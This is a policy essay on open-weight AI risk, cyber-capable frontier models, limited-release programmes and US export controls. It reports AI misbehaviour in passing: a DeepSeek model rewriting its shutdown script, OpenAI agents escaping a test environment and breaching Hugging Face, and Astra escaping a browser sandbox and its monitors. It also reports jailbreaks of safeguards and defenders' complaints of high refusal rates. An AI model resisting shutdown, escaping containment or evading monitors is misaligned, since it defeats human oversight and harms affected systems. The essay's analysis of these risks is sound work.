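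The trial is weaker evidence about other people and later models. Trained biologists can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Although the trial used closed models, it is still relevant to published weights because the companies had switched off their models' safety classifiers. Participants therefore had roughly the help that an unguarded open-weight model of the same ability would have given them.

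Such trials are rare. Hong and colleagues state that the link between test scores and performance in real laboratories remains understudied, citing sources that include the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

The objection is weaker for hacking, because a model can carry out the steps of a network attack itself, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to turn its advice into skilled manual work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions a finding by researchers at Dream that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers consider open models worth using, but not how much the agents added to what these attackers could have done without them.

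### What the developer can no longer do

People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor their use of the model or withdraw it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

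Some open models have weaker safeguards to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models. The model seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI pointed out that this matters little once someone runs it on their own machines.

One recent test hints at how much a host's guardrails affect a model's behavior. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The test measured misbehavior by the model, not misuse by a person, so these figures can't be applied to crime. But the guardrails belong to whoever hosts the model,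 and someone who downloads the weights has no reason to install them.

Defenders of open weights reply that criminals and spies misuse closed models too, so publication removes a protection that was never very strong. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is good evidence for this, since a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's hosted model in a sophisticated spying operation despite its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues add that a host may struggle to recognise misuse, because a request to find flaws in a program can come from an attacker or from the program's owner.

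The same episode also supports the case against publishing weights. Anthropic could detect the operation in mid-September 2025, investigate it and disrupt it because the model ran under its control. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no developer could have noticed. Hosted access therefore gives defenders a chance to catch misuse, but they may miss it or catch it only after it has begun.

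Open weights don't always remove every intermediary, because the cloud companies that rent out open models could watch for abuse on the developer's behalf. Such monitoring would probably catch careless criminals more often than intelligence services, which can afford their own machines.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can try to limit misuse even after a model's weights are published by removing dangerous material from the training data. The usual safeguards train a model to withhold knowledge it has, whereas filtering aims to keep it from learning that knowledge, so that there is less to recover if someone removes the safeguards.

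*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about biological threats from training data keeps that knowledge out of a model. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and showed no measurable loss on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, the filtered models resisted far better than models with safeguards added after training.

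*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It found that removing individual tokens from the training data did less damage to related useful abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because most safety research uses models much smaller than the ones that worry governments. For example, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

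O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know what to look for. Someone who already has the relevant papers needs a model that can reason about them, and a good general model probably can.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is easier for biology than for hacking. A small share of biological text deals with making pathogens more dangerous, and most users don't need it. Ordinary programming and cyber defence both depend on knowledge of software flaws, so a model without that knowledge would write insecure code and be useless for repairing it. Some developers seem willing to accept part of this loss. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno's *И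 в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Tools that find software vulnerabilities are also useful to the people who want to fix them. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company best known for distributing open models. Philip Rathle, a software executive, said in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that Hugging Face defended itself with open-source models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. In this case the limits on closed models hindered the defender, so restriction does not always favour defence.

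Defenders have other advantages. A company can inspect its own source code, check it with a model before release and watch its own systems for signs of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues relied on these advantages when they rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low. They stated that this rating assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

The second assumption is the weaker one. A model may find a software flaw in an hour, while a hospital may need months to install the fix without interrupting its work, and some of its equipment may be too old to fix. An attacker needs only one flaw that the hospital has left unfixed. A powerful model published without warning therefore tends to help attackers first, even if it makes software safer in the long run. The main argument for limited release is that restricting the model for a while gives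 defenders time.

Low prices help both attackers and defenders. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at one of its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal can use a cheap model to try thousands of targets, and a town council that cannot afford a security consultant can use one to check its own network. I expect criminals to adopt cheap models sooner, though nobody seems to have measured this well.

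Biology has no equivalent of a software update. A new vaccine takes months at best, and people have to make and distribute it. If a model did help someone produce a dangerous virus, publishing the model's weights would favour the attacker much more clearly than in computing. The main doubt in biology is whether the evidence shows that models add this capability, whereas in cybersecurity it is whether publication helps attackers more than defenders.

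### What publication offers in return

Supporters of open weights often compare them with open-source software, whose flaws outsiders can see and fix. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones, and that government restrictions are currently the greater risk. The comparison with software is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, and releasing a corrected version doesn't fix the copies that criminals keep.

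Publishing weights still has a real benefit in allowing outside scrutiny, and government testers rely on it too. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 by running the published weights itself on cloud computers, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were due to be published, and could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Researchers outside government have even less leverage with a developer that keeps its weights private.

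Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders scrutinize it, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6%, according to Actualno. Outsiders can test some of the remaining models, but probably not hundreds of them.

The American AI Action Plan also cites privacy, which is a simpler benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patient records there and adapt the model to them.

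Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old versions. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. A closed model's safeguards can also hinder other legitimate studies, such as one Kapoor and colleagues mention that simulated how people behave online, including when they behave badly.

Many of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A hospital summarising records privately or a scientist running a repeatable experiment can use one that is six months behind. Defending a network locally is different, because the attacker may have a newer model. Publishing models somewhat behind the frontier would therefore keep much of the benefit, but would mainly disadvantage security teams.

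### How far open models trail closed ones

If a company does not publish the weights of its frontier model, attackers can still use the best open-weight model already available. How far behind that model is can be measured by the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It combines results from many tests into one index and compares the dates on which closed and open models reached similar scores. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimates were three months and 7 points, so there is no sign in these figures that open models have been catching up quickly.

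Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, five months after Google released its closed Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the index and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5. The range of uncertainty for each model spans more than ten points, so the lag for any one model could be off by months, and the average lag is more reliable.

A general index may also miss the abilities that matter for misuse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) therefore looked only at hacking. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

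GLM-5.2 got about as far on the cyber range "The Last Ones" as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. Overall, it concluded that the leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warned against assuming that open models would soon match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

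CAISI had estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, a closed model eight months older. DeepSeek reported results level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The two disagree mainly because they used different tests. In CAISI's evaluation, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6, and was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Private tests are harder to prepare for, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and public questions may turn up in its training data.

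CAISI then used a method from school examinations to combine the results. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, assuming that the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would solve about three in four of the questions on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

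CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to look good, but its estimate is still more believable than that of DeepSeek, which also has an interest in looking good. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It adds that some hosts may run open models badly, which would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

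| Who measured | Open models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
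| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |

The lag also varies with the kind of hacking. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* describes tests in which GLM-5.2 found software flaws roughly as well as Claude Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that on a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so for about half of the flaws.

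Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which appeared in August 2026, may have closed much of that gap. Axios reported that, in Z.ai's own results, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at locating known flaws and came just behind them at exploiting flaws. DeepSeek's experience is a reason to wait for independent results. If the American models had their safeguards on, refusals may also have lowered their scores. UK AISI and CAISI switched safeguards off for the Kimi K3 comparison.

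The strongest model that participants in the biology trial used was GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher, so by April 2026 anyone could download a model with about the same general ability. The trial's findings are therefore some evidence about the open models of early 2026, though perhaps not about those at the end of the year.

### When someone else will publish anyway

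Advocates' best argument for publishing weights is that open models lag closed ones only briefly. If attackers will have an equally capable open model in four months whatever one company does, it may seem pointless for that company to withhold its weights. Chinese developers supply many of the strongest open models, and no agreement among G7 members binds them.

Publishing a model's weights adds less risk when a substitute will soon appear anyway, but it still adds some. If publication added €5 million of damage a month until a substitute appeared, it would cause €20 million of damage over a four-month lag and €40 million over eight months. A four-month lag matters most just after a big jump in capability, when defenders have the most repairs to make. A short lag also reduces the benefits of publishing early, because a hospital that waits will get an equivalent model a few months later.

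The argument also depends on the substitute model arriving just as soon if the first model is withheld. Other developers learn from a published model and build on it, so each release may lead to the next one sooner. And if every leading developer of open models expects another to publish, all of them could publish for that reason and so make the prediction true themselves.

OpenAI used similar reasoning before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It made a version as capable as possible in biology, tested it, and found that another open-weight model already performed about as well. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier. This was a sensible use of marginal risk, but the conclusion depended a good deal on what other companies had already released.

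The Chinese developer Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 and first gave the model to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen quoted a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of safety evaluation before the weights came out, which is little time for a hospital to install security fixes.

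Anthropic argued in a September report that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones.

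DeepSeek went further than Z.ai on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy that makes the availability of comparable models an explicit test for release. It will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes three levels. DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the best open ones after routine checks. A model that equals or beats the open ones but trails the closed frontier needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the closed frontier in even one dangerous field, DeepSeek must document a margin of safety before it publishes the weights. Otherwise, it may delay the release or limit the model's abilities.

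The policy sensibly puts the strictest conditions where marginal risk is likely to be highest, but DeepSeek alone decides whether a model meets them. Its thresholds also depend on how a model compares with its rivals, not on how much harm it could do. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a stronger closed model, a DeepSeek model can move from the strictest level to the middle one without becoming less dangerous.

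## Limited release by the developers

A developer that hosts its own model can choose its customers. It can keep the whole model for organisations it trusts, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or sell the model widely and reserve the riskiest abilities for approved users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September. Both companies said, in effect, that people who repair software should get a head start on people who attack it.

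### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced Mythos Preview, a model that could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

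Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. It named 11 partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants shared up to $100 million in usage credits and would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

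Press accounts said European banks were among those left out. JPMorganChase was the only bank on the published list, which is consistent with those accounts, but Anthropic didn't name the other 40 recipients, and these could include European banks.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of these organisations, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people affected is a sensible test for a developer that can serve only a few hundred organisations, but it favours big suppliers over the people who depend on them. A regional hospital would fail the test even if an attack would badly hurt its patients.

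NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access at about this time, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). They had waited about two months. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for access during those months.

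### Whether the concern was real

A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also promoting it, so independent tests matter. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step hacking test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

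Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's results from May, when a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones". "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

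The AI Security Institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because its test ranges have no active defenders. But it concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Many small firms and town councils have networks like that. The tests probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do, since the model's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

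The pace had also surprised the testers. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the faster trend by a wide margin. It was unclear whether their results were the start of a new trend or a single jump.

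### One model, several sets of safeguards

A hosted model usually has at least two layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Separate programs called classifiers screen what goes in and comes out, and can block an exchange even if the model did not refuse. A developer can switch the classifiers off for one customer and leave them on for others without changing the model. To change what the model itself refuses, the developer generally has to train a new version.

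OpenAI sells all of these combinations through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers the company introduced in August. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual outer guardrails, for work such as analysing malware or checking a fix. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that has extra training for security work and refuses fewer requests.

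OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits (working methods of attack that each use a flaw). The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue raised this only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Customers with Blue access therefore get help with everyday defence but hardly any with the work that most resembles an attack.

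Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement on 6 October, when it began transferring Glasswing members to an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December, lists three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
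| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must prove who they are and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must also provide evidence such as the organisation's security certificate and its testers' professional qualifications, and promise controls such as background checks. Approval covers an organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to do security work for clients. Some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data, are banned for everyone.

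The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains why an organisation might be refused. Anthropic considers whether it can verify the applicant, whom the work is ultimately for, and the laws where the applicant operates, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to give up access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. The US government helps review every new applicant for the top tier, an early form of the White House's later role in choosing users.

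Vetting can't show what an approved customer will do later, so Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep records of their use. This is awkward for foreign governments, because a ministry that uses the model to search its own software for weaknesses sends an American company both the code and a list of the weaknesses, possibly before it has fixed any. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. Until that option is available, a cautious ministry has a decent reason not to apply.

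### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a harder case in September because it wanted to sell Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses this label for a model that can find unknown flaws and build working exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. During testing, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

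*GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes the release terms of 3 September. A limited set of organisations got the model that day, and paying ChatGPT customers and API users were to get it within days. The API price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work at first, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow.

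A translator or an accountant could therefore use Astra soon after its launch, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview even from people with no interest in hacking. The disadvantage is that OpenAI's safeguards must hold against anyone with a subscription. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI also relies on classifiers, monitoring and, as its *Safety overview* (2026) explains, stricter refusals for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

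OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Defenders had already complained about refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

By November OpenAI was again limiting its strongest cyber model to a few customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* says the new model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse.

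### The case for serving defenders first

The defenders-first argument depends on the claim that the model is much better than existing tools at finding and exploiting flaws. Otherwise, early access would help defenders little, and general release would do little harm. UK AISI's tests support this claim about Mythos Preview, at least for weakly defended networks.

The argument also assumes that attackers will get similar abilities soon. If they never did, there would be no deadline, and a developer could keep the model to itself. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI, the strongest competitor, took less time. It says GPT-5.6 Sol completed "The Last Ones" in seven of ten attempts, and that model was in general use, with safeguards, by early August. The open-weight Kimi K3 was still far behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

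To keep attackers away from the model during the head start, the developer must stop thieves from taking the weights, as well as vet and monitor customers to help deal with dishonest ones. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that a draft of Anthropic's announcement leaked before the launch because of human error and a badly configured publishing system. Anthropic presumably protects its weights much better than its draft blog posts, but outsiders can't easily check.

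The selected defenders must then repair a good share of the flaws in their systems before the head start ends, and they must be the defenders whose failure would hurt the most people. The speed of repair is the weakest part of the argument, because someone has to confirm each flaw, then write, test and install a fix.

### What a head start is worth

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much depends on speed. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws that a new model can find, and that it fixes half of the remaining ones every three months. After *t* months with the model, it has fixed this share:

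share fixed = 1 − 0.5^(t/3)

An organisation with a four-month head start then fixes about 60% of the flaws, and one with a seven-month head start fixes about 80%. These head starts match UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. An organisation admitted three months into a four-month head start has one month left and fixes about 21%.

The three-month figure is an assumption, so the table also shows a much faster and a much slower organisation.

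| Months with the model | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every three months | Half fixed every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21% | 11% |
| 4 | 94% | 60% | 37% |
| 7 | 99% | 80% | 55% |

For an excluded ally, the date of admission matters a great deal. An organisation that starts three months late still has 794 of its 1,000 flaws when attackers catch up, while one that starts on time has 397. At this rate of repair, every three months of delay doubles the number of flaws left open, however long the head start lasts. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June were about two months behind the first group. If the first group had a four-month head start on attackers, the June group would have fixed 37% of their flaws in time instead of 60%. A G7 agreement that admits allied banks after half a year of talks could therefore come too late to help them much with that model,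 though it might help with the next one.

The arithmetic overstates the loss in one respect. A bank in Frankfurt runs a lot of software that it didn't write. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to fix Windows, the bank benefits when it installs the update, even if it has no access to the model itself. This is why Anthropic's preference for big suppliers makes sense. Exclusion hurts most where the flaws are in software the bank wrote for itself, or in the way it has connected its systems, because no supplier will find those flaws.

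In another respect, the calculation overstates the defenders' protection, because fixing 60% of the flaws reduces the danger by less than 60%. If five flaws could each let an intruder in, and each has a 60% chance of being fixed in time, the chance that all five are fixed is only about 8%. At 80% each, it rises to about 33%. Security teams do better than this if they fix the worst flaws first.

There is little published data on actual repairs. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security, a product based on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Dividing the second figure by the first would not give a valid repair rate, because the flaws came from different models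 and different software. Neither figure measures how long a typical repair took.

The Vanguard USA relays two accounts of OpenAI's search for flaws in the core of Linux with GPT-6 Cyber, and they differ on whether the flaws had been patched. According to CyberScoop, the owners had patched all 948 flaws. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues, and the whole search cost $1.2 million. That is under $1,300 per issue, so money may not be the main obstacle to writing fixes. But fixes protect a hospital only after it installs them, and neither account covers installation.

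The Claude Security figure shows that defenders outside the programmes can fix a lot with a model anyone can buy, without waiting for an invitation. They are still at a disadvantage against an attacker with a stronger model.

### Private companies choosing whom to protect

Anthropic and OpenAI had no public mandate to decide that one bank should repair its systems before another. They also know their own customers best, which in April meant large American technology companies. OpenAI still decides who enters Daybreak Red, though it seems uneasy about this role. CyberScoop quotes the company's view that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

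One argument for letting the developer choose who gets access is that someone has to, unless everyone is admitted, including attackers. The developer understands the model, can act within days and already has contracts with many of the relevant firms. These reasons justify an emergency arrangement better than a permanent one. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work.

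Both programmes have become broader and clearer since then. Anthropic's criteria are now public, and a refused applicant can reapply after seven days, although Anthropic will also judge the new application. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens a month.

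Organisations can also get help indirectly. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists security companies that use its cyber models in their own services, including CrowdStrike and Britain's Darktrace. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, along with $35 million in credits for open-source developers. For a small bank with no security researchers, indirect help is probably more useful than direct access, although it adds another company that can withdraw the service.

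### Misconduct by the developer's own systems

Customer checks do not restrict the people and programs inside the company that built the model. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, with no customer involved. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later.

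OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the model was more dangerous during OpenAI's own testing than in customers' use, because developers need to test models with the safeguards off. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its test systems better and increased monitoring. It later gave both models tasks so hard that they might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

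This is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself and was checking for a failure it already knew about. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when testers told it to try. The breach is a good argument for outside inspection of developers' internal work, but it gives little reason to drop the limits on customers, who could have used the same abilities on purpose.

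### What outside researchers lose

When Anthropic announced thousands of previously unknown flaws, it could not publish the details without helping attackers. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its written description of the flaw. The code changes if anyone alters the description. Once the flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company wrote the description in April. This guards against claims invented afterwards, but it doesn't let researchers repeat the work or count the false alarms.

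Outsiders need access to the model to check a developer's claims about it. UK AISI had access, and its report is much of the reason to take Anthropic's claims seriously. An independent researcher can now apply to the Cyber Verification Program with a passport and perhaps a live selfie, but only for Defense Access. To study how well the model writes exploits, she has to join an organisation that qualifies for a higher tier.

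Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to the Vanguard USA. The complaint is plausible, since Blue completed only 2% of the advanced requests by OpenAI's count. Daybreak Red solves the problem for researchers who are given access. Others can use the same open-weight models as the attackers. These models are weaker than GPT-6 Cyber but don't require approval.

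## Government control over who may use a model

A developer that hosts a model can choose its customers only as long as its government allows it. In June 2026 the US government used export law for the first time to control who could use an AI model, restricting access to two Anthropic models for less than three weeks. Since then, officials have relied mostly on requests and partner lists, which are harder to challenge in court.

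### The June 2026 order

Ten days before that order, the Trump administration had chosen a voluntary approach. Its executive order of 2 June told officials to design, by 1 August, a framework for developers to show powerful models to the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that the final text states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

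Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strict protections against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

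Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the White House on Friday 12 June, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The administration and Anthropic dispute what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and called the affair a misunderstanding.

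At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. According to Anthropic, he gave no details of the concern.

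This was formally a licensing requirement, not a ban, so in theory Anthropic could have applied for licences. But the requirement took effect at once, and the company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

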